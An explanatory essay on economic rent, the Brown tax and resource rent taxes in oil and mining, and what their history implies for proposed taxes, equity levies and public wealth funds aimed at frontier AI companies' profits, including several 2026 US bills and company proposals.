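# What Resource Rent Tax Battles Predict About Taxing Frontier AI Windfalls

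## Economic rent and the taxes designed to capture it

Since the 1970s, governments have looked for a way to tax the exceptional profits of oil and mining without discouraging investment. Norway has kept a 78 per cent tax on petroleum, while Australia dropped its Resource Super Profits Tax (RSPT), a 40 per cent tax on mining, within two months of announcing it in 2010. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Whether a government could tax their profits in the same way, and whether the tax would survive the industry's opposition, depends first on what resource taxes fall on and how they work.

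Economic rent is income from an activity above the minimum that would have persuaded someone to undertake it before any money was invested. If an oil company needs $40 a barrel to develop a field and bring the oil to market, and it sells the oil for $70, the other $30 is rent. The $40 covers wages, steel, fuel and the normal return, which is the risk-adjusted return investors need in order to invest at all. Accountants count the normal return as profit, but economists count it as a cost because the field would not be developed without it.

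Rent arises in oil and mining because some deposits cost less to work than others, and the price has to cover the costs of the most expensive deposit that buyers still need. Freebairn (2015), in *Reconsidering royalty and resource rent taxes for Australian mining*, reports that extraction at Australia's better mines costs between 20 per cent less (for liquefied natural gas) and 50 per cent less (for steaming coal) than at mines that only just break even. Boadway and Keen (2009), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design*, point out that a tax on that difference could be just under 100 per cent without changing what anyone does, since the company would still get the minimum it needs to do the work. They add that other industries also earn rents, from patents, superior management, good locations and barriers to competition. Resource rents stand out for their size and for how long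 they can last.

Quasi-rent is income that looks like surplus once a company has spent its money, but that the company had to expect before the spending was worthwhile. Boadway and Keen give an example in which exploration costs $10 million and has one chance in ten of finding a deposit worth $160 million, which then costs nothing to extract. A company needs ten attempts on average to find a deposit, so each success has to cover $100 million of exploration. The most that the state can take from a success without deterring exploration is therefore $60 million, and only that much is rent. The other $100 million is quasi-rent. A tax inspector who arrives after a discovery and sees only the $10 million spent on it might conclude that the state can safely take $150 million. But a company that expects such a tax will never explore, because a success would repay only its own cost and not that of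 the nine failures.

The distinction also matters politically. Before exploration starts, a government that threatens to tax too much will get no exploration. Once the oil is flowing, the company will keep pumping as long as the price covers its running costs, so the government can raise the tax with little visible effect. Boadway and Keen stress that even a wholly benevolent government faces a different incentive after companies have invested, and that investors who foresee this may stay away whatever the government promises.

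A windfall is a very large, unexpected profit, and it may or may not be rent. If a distant war doubles the price of oil, the owner of a producing field gets a windfall, and most of it is rent, since hardly anyone drilled in the hope of a war. The profit of an explorer who finds a $160 million deposit at odds of one in ten might also be called a windfall, but most of it is not rent, since the explorer drilled in the hope of such a find. A company that works the lowest-cost field in a steady market may earn a large rent every year without ever getting a windfall.

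### The Brown tax

In 1948 the MIT economist E. Cary Brown described a tax that falls on rent without requiring anyone to measure it. Morrow (2017), in *Government as Investor*, explains the mechanism. Suppose a company buys a machine for 100 and the tax rate is 40 per cent. Under Brown's scheme the company deducts the whole 100 at once, rather than gradually over the machine's life as it would under an ordinary income tax. Its tax bill falls by 40 in the year of purchase, so the state has in effect put up 40 of the 100. From then on the state takes 40 per cent of whatever the machine earns. Brown wrote that the government "would literally be a partner" in the investment. The government has no say, however, in which machines the company buys.

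Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave had worked out part of this four years earlier. They showed that when losses are fully deductible, the state shares losses as well as gains, so the tax lowers an investment's risk in the same proportion as its return. Under Brown's tax, the state also pays its share of the purchase price at the start. For a company with enough other taxable profit, an immediate deduction has the same effect as a cash payment. A company with no other income has nothing to deduct the cost from, so under the pure Brown tax the state pays its share of costs in cash when they occur and takes the same share of receipts.

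The algebra is short. Let a project cost C today and return R a year later, and let investors require a return of r. A sum of R next year is worth R/(1 + r) today, so the value of the project before tax is

V = R/(1 + r) − C.

Now let the state pay a share t of the cost and take a share t of the receipts. The investor puts up (1 − t)C and gets (1 − t)R, and the project is worth

(1 − t)R/(1 + r) − (1 − t)C = (1 − t)V.

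Under a Brown tax, a project's value after tax is (1 − t) times its value before tax. As long as t is below 100 per cent, any investment worth making before tax is still worth making after it, so the tax is neutral.

For example, if a project costs 100 and returns 150 a year later, and investors require a 10 per cent return, its value before tax is 150/1.1 − 100, or 36.4. Under a 40 per cent Brown tax, the investor pays 60 of the cost and keeps 90 of the return, so the project is worth 90/1.1 − 60, or 21.8, which is 60 per cent of its value before tax. A project that costs 100 and returns 110 earns only the normal return, so it is worth zero before tax. After tax, the investor pays 60 and receives 66, and the value is still zero. The state takes nothing of value from this second project because it earns no rent.

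The result applies to the size and timing of a project as well as the decision to go ahead. A company choosing between a large platform and a small one, or between drilling now and drilling in three years, loses 40 per cent of the value of each option, so it picks the one it would have picked without the tax.

*An Analysis of Australian Petroleum Taxes* points out that the Brown tax is neutral on its own, but that assessing it before an ordinary income tax worsens the distortion the income tax already causes. A neutral tax also leaves a worthwhile project worthwhile, but the project may no longer beat its rivals for a company's limited funds. Frontier Economics' *Economic Analysis of the RSPT* (2010), a consultancy's critique of the Australian proposal, argues that a company that cannot raise enough capital for all its good projects may prefer a country that lets it keep more of the rent.

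### The resource rent tax

Finance ministries have an obvious reason to object to the Brown tax, because it requires them to pay oil and mining companies years before any revenue comes in. In 1975 the economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed the resource rent tax to avoid this problem. The state pays nothing at the start. Instead, the company carries its losses forward, increases them each year at a set interest rate called the uplift, and pays tax only after its receipts have recovered the accumulated total.

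With an uplift of 10 per cent, the loss of 100 on the project that returns 150 grows to 110 by the following year. Receipts of 150 exceed that by 40, and the tax is 40 per cent of the excess, or 16. The investor keeps 134, which is worth 121.8 today. Subtracting the initial cost of 100 leaves 21.8, the same as under the Brown tax. If the receipts had come in two yearly instalments of 60 and 95, the first would have cut the balance from 110 to 50, and the uplift would have raised that to 55. The second would have exceeded the balance by 40, so the tax would again be 16, a year later.

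*The Impossibility of a Neutral Resource Rent Tax* (Smith, 1999) describes the resource rent tax as a Brown tax in which the state borrows its share of the costs from the company, which explains why the two taxes should give the same result. In the example, the state owes the company 40 at the start and 44 a year later. It repays the 44 out of its 60 share of the receipts and keeps 16. The uplift is the interest rate on this hidden loan, and if the state is certain to repay, the company loses nothing by lending.

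### What happens when projects fail

But the state repays out of its share of the project's receipts, and some projects have none. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns either 240 or nothing, with equal chance, and investors hold enough such projects for the wins and losses to average out, so they still require 10 per cent. The average return of 120 is worth 109.1 today, which is 9.1 more than the project costs. A 40 per cent Brown tax leaves investors 60 per cent of that gain, or 5.5.

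Under a resource rent tax with a 10 per cent uplift, if the project succeeds, the investor pays tax of 52 on 240 − 110 = 130 and keeps 188. If it fails, the investor has only a tax loss of 110 and no income to use it against. The average of 188 and nothing is 94, worth 85.5 today, so the project is now worth −14.5 and investors abandon it. The fall of 20 from 5.5 comes entirely from the loan, because the state defaults on a debt of 44 half the time, and an even chance of losing 44 next year costs 20 today.

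One remedy is a loss refund, in which the state pays the company the tax value of a loss it cannot use. Here the state would pay 44 in cash after a failure, which would raise the average receipt to 116 and make the project worth 5.5 again.

Without a refund for losses, even a low-rate resource rent tax can take a large share of a project's expected rent. Frontier Economics worked through a project that costs 100 and returns 300 or nothing with equal chance, for investors who require a 20 per cent return. Its expected rent is 30. A 10 per cent tax with no refund collects 18 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, leaving the company to bear the whole loss. The tax collects 9 on average, which is 30 per cent of the expected rent.

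Ray Ball and John Bowers, two early critics, made this complaint in the subtitle of their 1980s monograph, *The Resource Rent Tax: A Penalty on Risk-Taking*. Garnaut has since come to support the refund. His *132nd Henry George Address* (2023) advocated replacing company income tax with a cash flow tax that would give companies a cash credit, at the tax rate, in any year when their cash flow was negative. He complained that under the present company tax "success is taxed, and failure is not compensated", and noted that an established company such as the miner Rio Tinto can deduct a failed venture from its other profits, while a newcomer cannot. Brown thought in 1948 that immediate deduction with a fairly long carry-forward of losses would "probably come very close" to a full refund. That is reasonable for a company with a steady income, but wrong for one whose only project fails.

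### Can the uplift do the work of a refund?

A government that will not pay refunds can try to compensate investors for the risk of never recovering their losses by raising the uplift. Garnaut and Clunies Ross (1979), in *The Neutrality of the Resource Rent Tax*, accepted that this strictly works only when the uplift is correctly matched to the discount rate each investor uses to judge a project. The state would therefore have to set the tax separately for every mine or field. They thought this would require far too much information and would itself make business more uncertain, so they proposed ways to make do with a single general rate. They still held that the tax would distort less than conventional royalties and income tax.

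The arithmetic supports their worry. For the investor to be no worse off than under the Brown tax, the loan has to be worth what the investor lent. If p is the chance that the project succeeds and the company can use its deduction, an investor who requires a 10 per cent return needs an uplift u such that 1 + u = 1.1/p. If p is 1, u is 10 per cent. For a project that succeeds four times in five, it is 37.5 per cent, and for the even gamble above, it is 120 per cent. For a company whose only asset is the one-in-ten exploration well, it is 1,000 per cent.

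No single uplift rate will suit every project, and a rate high enough to make the risky project worthwhile is far too generous to the safe one. At an uplift of 120 per cent, the project that returns 150 would have a deduction of 220 and would never pay any tax. Worse, the deduction could make wasteful spending profitable for a company with ample taxable receipts. Every extra 100 it spent would cut next year's tax by 88, so another well costing 100 would be worth drilling even if it brought in only 37.

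Later work examined whether a neutral uplift exists even for a single project that the government knows everything about. Fraser (1993), in *On the Neutrality of the Resource Rent Tax*, modelled a company that must decide how much capacity to build before it knows how much ore is in the ground, and concluded that this depends on the profit margin and on how uncertain the deposit is. Smith refined the model. A higher uplift makes each extra unit of spending more attractive, the chance that the deduction goes unused makes it less attractive, and at some uplift the two effects cancel. In his example, the neutral uplift depends on a profitability ratio, which is the present value of what a unit of capacity earns if there is enough ore to use it, divided by the unit's cost. With a safe interest rate of 5 per cent between investing and producing, the neutral uplift is 57.5 per cent at a ratio of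 3 and 16.7 per cent at a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 2 or below, the only neutral uplift is so high that the state never collects anything.

Smith's own contribution was to let the company make more than one decision, as real companies do.

Suppose that it can pay to learn more about the deposit before it builds. The uplift that was neutral without this option now rewards the company for spending too much on information. At a ratio of 2.5 and a tax rate of 50 per cent, it becomes worthwhile to pay 61 per cent more for the survey than it would be without tax. If the survey brings good news, the deduction is certain to be usable and the high uplift becomes a gift, so the company overbuilds. At a ratio of 5 and a tax rate of 90 per cent it would build more than twice the capacity that the largest possible deposit could fill. (The search for entirely new deposits is another matter. There the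 tax discourages spending, unless the uplift is so high that no tax ever falls due.)

If the company can instead delay production, waiting shrinks its tax, because its deduction grows faster than money in the bank. With interest at 3 per cent and a tax rate of 50 per cent, Smith found that the company would delay long enough to eliminate all the expected tax revenue at ratios of up to 5, and 94 per cent of it at a ratio of 10. If the company can choose when to invest and the price rises steadily, it invests too early. In one case the best time to build was when the ratio reached 3, but under a 75 per cent tax the company would build at 1.5, and the state would collect 0.5 per cent of the revenue it had expected.

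These figures come from a simplified model with one deposit, constant costs and a company free to delay mining indefinitely. A lease that required production would prevent some of the delay. Smith argued that the effects run in the same direction in general, and that they are small when a mine is very profitable and the tax rate is moderate. But few mines look very profitable in advance. Most of the rich ones are lucky results of exploration that had modest prospects at the start. A tax that neither deters such exploration nor undertaxes its successes needs both a high uplift and a high rate, the combination that causes the most waste afterwards. Australia faced this problem with its resource rent tax on offshore petroleum, and in 1990 it cut the uplift on development spending below the uplift on exploration.

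The Brown tax avoids these problems because it multiplies the value of every option by the same fraction. In principle, so does a resource rent tax with a guaranteed refund. Smith credits the reasoning to his earlier work with George Fane. If the state is sure to pay its share of the costs eventually, with interest, the company's claim is as safe as a government bond. The bond rate is then the right uplift for every project, and nobody needs to know the odds. The RSPT relied on this argument, which holds only if investors believe that the state will pay. Lund (2015), in *Optimal resource rent taxation when nations are credit constrained*, observes that many countries will be unable or unwilling to take on the risk.

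### Rent that can move, and the royalty

The arithmetic so far assumes that the tax office can see every cost, which Freebairn doubts. He divides what a resource rent tax measures as rent into three parts: true rent on the deposit, monopoly profit (which he thinks is close to zero in world mineral markets), and quasi-rent on the exploration skill, technology and management that made the mine cheap to run. Unlike the ore, this expertise can leave the country. If it could earn 12 per cent somewhere without the tax, then under a 40 per cent tax it has to earn 12/(1 − 0.4), or 20 per cent, before the company will use it in an Australian mine. The objection applies to know-how that a company already owns and could use elsewhere, because the company has no purchase to deduct. If it buys the technology and deducts the price, the state has paid its share, as in the Brown arithmetic, and the objection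 fails. Freebairn says it is challenging to estimate how much of the measured rent comes from know-how that companies already own.

A royalty, the older way of charging for minerals, takes a fixed share of receipts with no deduction for costs. The table compares a 10 per cent royalty with the other two taxes for three projects that each cost 100.

| What the project returns after a year | Value before tax | After 40% Brown tax | After 40% resource rent tax (10% uplift, no refund) | After 10% royalty |
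|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10.0 |
| 150 | 36.4 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 22.7 |
| 240 or nothing, equal chance | 9.1 | 5.5 | −14.5 | −1.8 |

On the rich project the royalty raises 15, almost the same as the 16 from the resource rent tax. But it takes 11 from the project that only just pays its way, and it makes any sure project that returns less than about 122 not worth starting. Neither tax on rent would deter any of these projects. On a risky project the comparison can favour the royalty, as the last row shows, although the royalty there also collects less than half as much on average. Smith criticised the resource rent tax but thought that one with a modest rate and uplift might still distort less than the usual royalties, or raise more. Freebairn judged the comparison ambiguous. A royalty brings in money from the first barrel, and the state needs to know only how much a company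 sold and at what price, not its costs. For those reasons Boadway and Keen, among others, have recommended that governments charge a royalty and a resource rent tax together.

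## The case for treating AI windfalls like oil wealth

Supporters of a special tax on frontier AI companies make two arguments. Economists argue that these companies may come to earn large rents, which a government can tax without discouraging investment. Politicians, mostly on the American left, argue that AI draws on knowledge the public created, so the public should share in the proceeds, as Alaskans do with their state's oil. The first argument leads to a tax on exceptional profits, but a government that claims to own part of AI might instead ask for shares in the companies.

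### The efficiency argument

The economists Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), start from a worry about government revenue. Rich countries rely mainly on taxing wages. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay. If ε is 0.5 and capital takes a third of output, roughly its share today, the ceiling is 50 per cent. If AI pushes capital's share up to four fifths, the ceiling falls to 18 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood would have governments lean more on consumption taxes as that happens, and get better at finding and taxing rent.

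To show what a tax on rent does, they model an economy that produces its output from two ingredients. People can build more ordinary capital by saving, but nobody can make more of the fixed factor, of which land is the classic case. Output is

Y = A · K^γ · F^(1−γ),

where K is capital, F is the fixed factor, A is productivity and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, capital earns the share γ of output and the fixed factor earns the rest.

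Suppose γ is 0.7, so that of every 100 of output, 70 goes to the owners of capital and 30 to the owners of the fixed factor. A 90 per cent tax on income from the fixed factor takes 27 of that 30. Its owners cannot supply less of it, and renting it out for the remaining 3 brings in more than leaving it idle. The owners of capital still earn 70, so nobody saves less and output stays at 100.

A tax on capital does much more damage. Savers in the model keep adding to capital until its return after tax falls to the lowest they will accept. If the state takes 20 per cent of the return, the return before tax must be a quarter higher to reach that minimum, so capital has to be scarcer. With γ at 0.7, and ignoring wear and tear, the economy ends up with 52 per cent less capital and 41 per cent less output.

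Korinek and Lockwood then ask how high the tax on the fixed factor should go. If the government cannot raise consumption taxes beyond some limit, because of evasion for example, the best tax on the fixed factor satisfies

Cov(u′(cᵢ), fᵢ) = 0,

where fᵢ is how much of the factor person i owns and u′(cᵢ) is how much an extra dollar of spending is worth to that person. As long as the owners are richer than everyone else, an extra dollar is worth less to them, and the covariance is negative. Taxing them a little more and sharing out the money then makes people better off on average and costs nothing in output. The government should keep raising the rate until owning the factor no longer goes with being rich.

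A tax office may be unable to tell income from ordinary capital apart from income from a fixed factor, and would then have to tax both at one rate. Only the part of the tax that falls on capital does harm. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best single rate is therefore higher than it would be if all the income came from ordinary capital. The rate should be higher still when the fixed factor earns a larger share of income or when fewer people own it.

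Korinek and Lockwood's examples of fixed factors in an AI economy include radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can replicate. But most talk of AI windfalls concerns the profits that a few dominant companies earn from market power. Korinek and Lockwood extend their result to these monopoly profits by argument, not in their formal model. Any return above the competitive level is rent, so a government that could identify it could take nearly all of it. For chips, they say that taxing the companies that own them would discourage investment, but taxing the monopoly profits of the companies that make them would not.

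The step from land to monopoly is the weakest part of the argument, because land exists whether or not anyone expects to profit from it. A frontier AI model exists because investors paid for it, and they had to expect the successes to cover the failures, as explorers do when they drill ten wells to find one deposit. Korinek and Lockwood warn that governments may struggle to distinguish true rents from quasi-rents, and that a high profit may be the reward for a risk that paid off. A cash flow tax like Brown's can isolate the rent in theory, but they think it would be difficult in practice to treat losses and gains equally. Their result supports taxing whatever part of AI profit is rent, but it doesn't show how large that part is.

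### The ownership argument

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, makes a more direct claim in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which he introduced in June 2026. The bill's findings call AI a "public resource" whose economic value comes from humanity's collective intelligence, including books, computer code, journalism, scientific research and conversations. According to the findings, a small number of "oligarchs" essentially stole the work of hundreds of millions of people, without permission or payment. Sanders cites Alaska as a precedent. Its Permanent Fund, which the state set up 50 years ago with oil revenue, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

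Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, likewise describe the public as a co-owner of AI and call a tax the best way to secure that status.

Others point to public money. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue of options from a Vanderbilt University policy group, Ramzanali (2026) notes that AI builds on decades of government-funded research. Ramzanali also counts $75 billion in federal tax breaks that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received in 2025, and concludes that AI has almost certainly cost the public purse far more than it has contributed. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, made a similar case in a 2025 plan from his office, arguing that the companies driving AI should help preserve the foundations they built on, such as education and infrastructure. He treats the money as upkeep, so his argument does not depend on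 the public owning anything.

An oil company earns rent from a field that is cheap to pump because its rivals cannot pump the same oil, but any number of companies can train models on the same public text. If they all had that text on equal terms, competition would pass the benefit on to customers in lower prices, and no company would earn rent from it. AI companies' rent would have to come from something rivals lack, such as chips, private data or the best engineers.

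Sanders could reply that an owner's claim to payment does not depend on the user's profits, since a landowner can charge rent to a tenant who makes none. But that reasoning supports a charge for use, like a mining royalty, better than it supports a tax on exceptional profits. And if the complaint is that companies took creative work without permission, the writers and programmers who made it have a stronger claim than the public.

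In *How to Tax AI Profits*, the writer Dror Poleg borrows from Norway's approach to oil wealth without claiming that the public owns AI. He worries about the "resource curse", in which countries that discover oil or minerals become richer on paper while their institutions grow weaker or more corrupt. He expects the stock market listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to strain American institutions in a similar way. He proposes a National Success Fund to hold part of the revenue from capital gains taxes, company listings, unexpectedly high corporate tax receipts and levies on spectrum or data centres. An independent body would run the fund under fixed rules, out of reach of the annual budget. Poleg stresses that this would not require nationalising AI companies or punishing their founders.

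Poleg's plan copies Norway's fund but not the high petroleum tax that made it large. Poleg's fund would draw mostly on existing taxes. It would stop politicians from spending the money too quickly but would do little to increase the amount collected.

### Taking shares instead of taxing profits

A tax on AI profits would currently raise little from the companies best known for AI. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Investors still value these companies highly because they expect large profits later, and Sanders wants to take a share of that expected value now. He told the Senate on 1 June 2026 that he would tax the companies' stock instead of their profits, calling the stock "far more valuable", according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

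His bill covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. It defines AI business to include data centres, chips and other computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, so it would reach chipmakers and cloud companies as well as AI developers. A company that also does other business would have 90 days to separate its AI business, and would pay the tax only on the separated part.

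The company would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury, in proportion across every class of its stock, until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Sanders calls the tax one-time, but the bill would also require the company to give the Treasury one new share for every share it issues later, including those it gives to employees. A company that underpaid would owe 60 per cent of its shares instead of 50.

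The shares would go into a fund run by a seven-member commission, which the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. The commission would vote the shares and put as many directors on each company's board as the shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even at the expense of the company's profits. Sanders regards this control, which no tax on profits would provide, as a central purpose of the bill, and told AP that the public needed "a significant seat at the table".

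Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care, education and housing. If a company were worth $1 trillion, and the tax did not change that, the Treasury's half would be worth $500 billion and the yearly payout would be $25 billion. The source of the cash is less clear, because under the bill no payout may require the fund to sell its shares. The money would have to come from dividends, which unprofitable companies seldom pay, or from sales the commission chose to make. The fund would start with a claim on profits not yet earned, unlike Alaska's, which started with cash from oil already sold.

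Korinek and Lockwood like public shareholdings partly because they work as insurance. The shares would earn little if AI stalls but a great deal if it replaces much human work, which is when revenue from wage taxes would fall. But Korinek and Lockwood envision governments buying the stakes with tax revenue, while Sanders would take the shares without paying for them. His proposal is closer to what they call a tax on initial capital, a levy on existing wealth. In theory, such a levy does less damage than a continuing tax on the normal return, provided that nobody expected it. They consider it unworkable in practice because owners would see it as expropriation and fear that the government might do it again.

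Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) is sympathetic and does not entirely oppose taking company stock, but it objects that public ownership would tie the public interest to corporate profits and share prices. Sanders tries to avoid this by giving the public directors goals other than profit. But the conflict would remain, because a commission that slowed a company down for safety reasons would also shrink the payments to every American.

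### What the companies have proposed

The idea that AI companies should share their gains began as a proposal for voluntary promises. In 2020, *The Windfall Clause*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large. A company would give up little by making the promise while such profits were still unlikely. No frontier AI company has publicly adopted the clause. The closest equivalent was the cap OpenAI placed on its investors' returns in 2019 and dropped when it restructured in 2025.

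Companies have since begun proposing government policies. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, in a paper quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. According to The Decoder, the paper also recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. In its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

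Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further, offering the government 5 per cent of the company and suggesting that other AI companies do the same. The Fulcrum estimates that such stakes would be worth around $800 billion in total if companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta joined in. At the 5 per cent payout in Sanders's bill, they would yield $40 billion a year, about a third of 1 per cent of the almost $12 trillion that Prospect says American workers earned in 2024. Prospect doubts that any such fund could replace the wages lost if AI displaced even a small fraction of workers, and suggests that companies may support the idea to fend off regulation.

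Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the industry supporters of a sovereign wealth fund, which overstates what the company had said. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed such funds as one of nine categories of ideas to study, and said the ideas did not necessarily represent the company's positions. Anthropic also said that taxes on computing or on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue.

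Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) bases its recommendations on the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, the government would let savers hold stakes in AI companies through existing capital accounts, which now allow only index funds. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the country would need new sources of tax revenue, and might need a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or a way of sharing company equity. Anthropic says it is less certain what to do in that case. In the same month, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax.

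Unlike a resource rent tax, which responds to profits, Anthropic's larger measures would start when enough people had lost their jobs. If AI companies earned enormous rents while employment held up, the public would get little of the money under Anthropic's plan.

### What the American proposals of 2026 would tax

Members of Congress put forward a series of AI taxes during 2026. The table sorts the main ones by what they would tax.

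| Sponsor | What the proposal would tax | Does it target rent? |
|---|---|---|
| Schatz (planned) | AI companies' revenue, at progressive rates | No |
| Casar | The value of tokens or AI revenue, whichever raises more | No |
| Wyden (draft) | Gross receipts of US data centre operators | No |
| Salinas | Electricity used by data centres | No |
| Kelly | Digital advertising revenue, AI usage and "excess profits" | Only the tax on excess profits |
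| Sanders | Half of each large AI company's shares | No, it takes half of everything, including rent |

The most common target is revenue. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a tax on AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining workers, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in August. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), a company would owe 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its AI revenue, whichever is more, while unemployment is 5 per cent or less, and the rates would rise with unemployment.

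A tax on revenue has the same flaw as a royalty on minerals. Suppose two companies each have revenue of $100 million, but one needs $50 million to cover its costs and a normal return while the other needs $97 million. A 3 per cent revenue tax takes $3 million from each, which is 6 per cent of the first company's rent and all of the second's.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed a tax on data centre operators' gross receipts. Representative Andrea Salinas, also of Oregon, proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity use, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. An operator would pay either tax even if its data centre made no profit.

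Wyden would also stop data centre owners from deducting the full cost of equipment at once, as would a bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes both plans, warns that they may drive AI investment overseas. The immediate deduction makes the Brown tax neutral, so removing it would move the corporate income tax further from a tax on rent. But the present rules are not neutral either, because companies can also deduct the interest on their loans. Korinek and Lockwood point out that the two deductions together can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy. To tax rent alone, Congress would keep the immediate deduction and abolish the one for interest.

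Kelly's bill, introduced in September, contains the proposal closest to a rent tax. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes three taxes, including one on AI companies' "excess profits", which would pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Whether that tax would fall only on rent depends on how much profit it exempts as a normal return and how it treats losses. Polls show majority support for taxing AI, but neither Kelly nor Sanders had a co-sponsor by late September.

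Ramzanali's catalogue has a similar balance. Its 34 options include ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, four on automation and ten on AI companies or their products, plus five general tax reforms. Only a windfall profits tax specifically targets exceptional profit. Public ownership, also on the list, would capture rent along with everything else the company earned.

Most of these proposals have other purposes. Ramzanali notes that taxes can make data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discourage layoffs and limit the power of large companies. A tax on electricity or tokens may suit some of those aims better than a tax on rent. Revenue taxes would also raise money immediately, while many AI companies are still making losses. Under a Brown tax, the government would instead have to start by paying its share of the companies' costs.

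## The case against a special tax on AI profits

Most economists who oppose a special tax on AI profits accept that a tax on pure rent would not distort investment. They doubt that AI companies earn much rent, that a tax office could identify it, or that Congress should tax it in only one industry.

### The reward for risky invention

*The Unworkable Solution* (Davidson, 2025), written for the Centre for Independent Studies, a free-market think tank in Sydney, makes the fullest argument that rent taxes punish inventors. It attacks a July 2025 proposal by the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy. The Commission proposed a 5 per cent tax on every company's net cash flow and a lower company tax rate for all but the largest companies.

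The Commission had relied on the economist Chris Murphy, who estimated that 54 per cent of the profits Australia taxes are rent from land, minerals and market power. Davidson replies that a company's accounts don't show how much of its profit is rent. A high margin may come from a monopoly, but it may also come from good software, a trusted brand or a gamble that paid off. He also faults Murphy for assuming that foreign capital would flow in freely and for ignoring the disruption the change would cause.

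Davidson's main example is a technology company that spends heavily on software, design and marketing and makes losses for years. When it succeeds, the tax office treats its margin as rent. But investors funded the company because they hoped to earn that margin, which makes much of it quasi-rent.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose that launching a frontier AI company costs $10 billion, and that one attempt in five succeeds and earns $60 billion. Ignoring interest, investors get back an average of $12 billion per attempt. If the state takes 40 per cent of the winner's $50 billion profit and does nothing for the losers, the winner keeps $40 billion and the average return falls to $8 billion. Nobody who foresees the tax will pay $10 billion to try.

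If the state also refunds 40 per cent of each loser's costs, the average return rises to $11.2 billion and the attempt becomes worthwhile again. Davidson knows this, and much of his case rests on the claim that no government can credibly promise full refunds. In practice, he says, governments make companies carry losses forward at an interest rate that politicians choose. Refunds would come due in a recession, when many companies fail at once and the state is short of money. Once investors have spent their money, a government can also limit the refunds or redefine what it taxes. Even the Commission's cash flow tax would not have refunded losses.

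Norway pays oil companies the tax value of their losses, so Davidson goes too far when he says that no government can do this. Investors also don't need to be certain of getting the refunds. In the AI example they would still go ahead if they expected to receive at least 62.5 per cent of what was promised. If a success earned $52 billion instead of $60 billion, they would need to expect 92.5 per cent, so doubt about refunds stops the least promising ventures first.

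Two of his other objections depend on the same doubt. He argues that the tax office would have to know every company's cost of capital, which is impossible. A Brown tax would not require this, because the state never chooses an uplift. He also argues that a government cannot fund risky projects with risk-free borrowing. He is right that taxpayers would carry risk, but they would receive the same share of the gains as of the losses.

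Refunds may be politically harder for AI than for oil. In the example, the Treasury would send $4 billion to the backers of every failed AI company, and the politicians who now want to tax AI have shown no interest in doing that. If the government instead waited until the winners were obvious and taxed only them, it would have shared none of the losses, and investors in the next risky technology would take that into account.

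### Profits that rivals can compete away

A competitor can train a model that does much the same job as an AI company's, whereas a miner has its ore body to itself for as long as the ore lasts.

Brian Albrecht is chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre generally sceptical of antitrust action. In February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, he published an article that RealClearMarkets lists as *DeepSeek Is a Reminder That There's No AI Monopoly*. If he is right, any exceptional profits in AI will not last long.

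Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues against a tax on all capital, but his point about obsolescence also bears on rent. Fast progress makes last year's equipment less valuable, and investors have to earn back that loss as well as a return on their money. An investor who pays $100,000 for a machine might give up $5,000 a year in interest. If better machines halve its value within a year, the machine has to earn $55,000 in that year to break even. An outsider might call that 55 per cent return rent, but none of it is. Similarly, a model that rivals overtake in a year has to earn back nearly its whole cost in that year.

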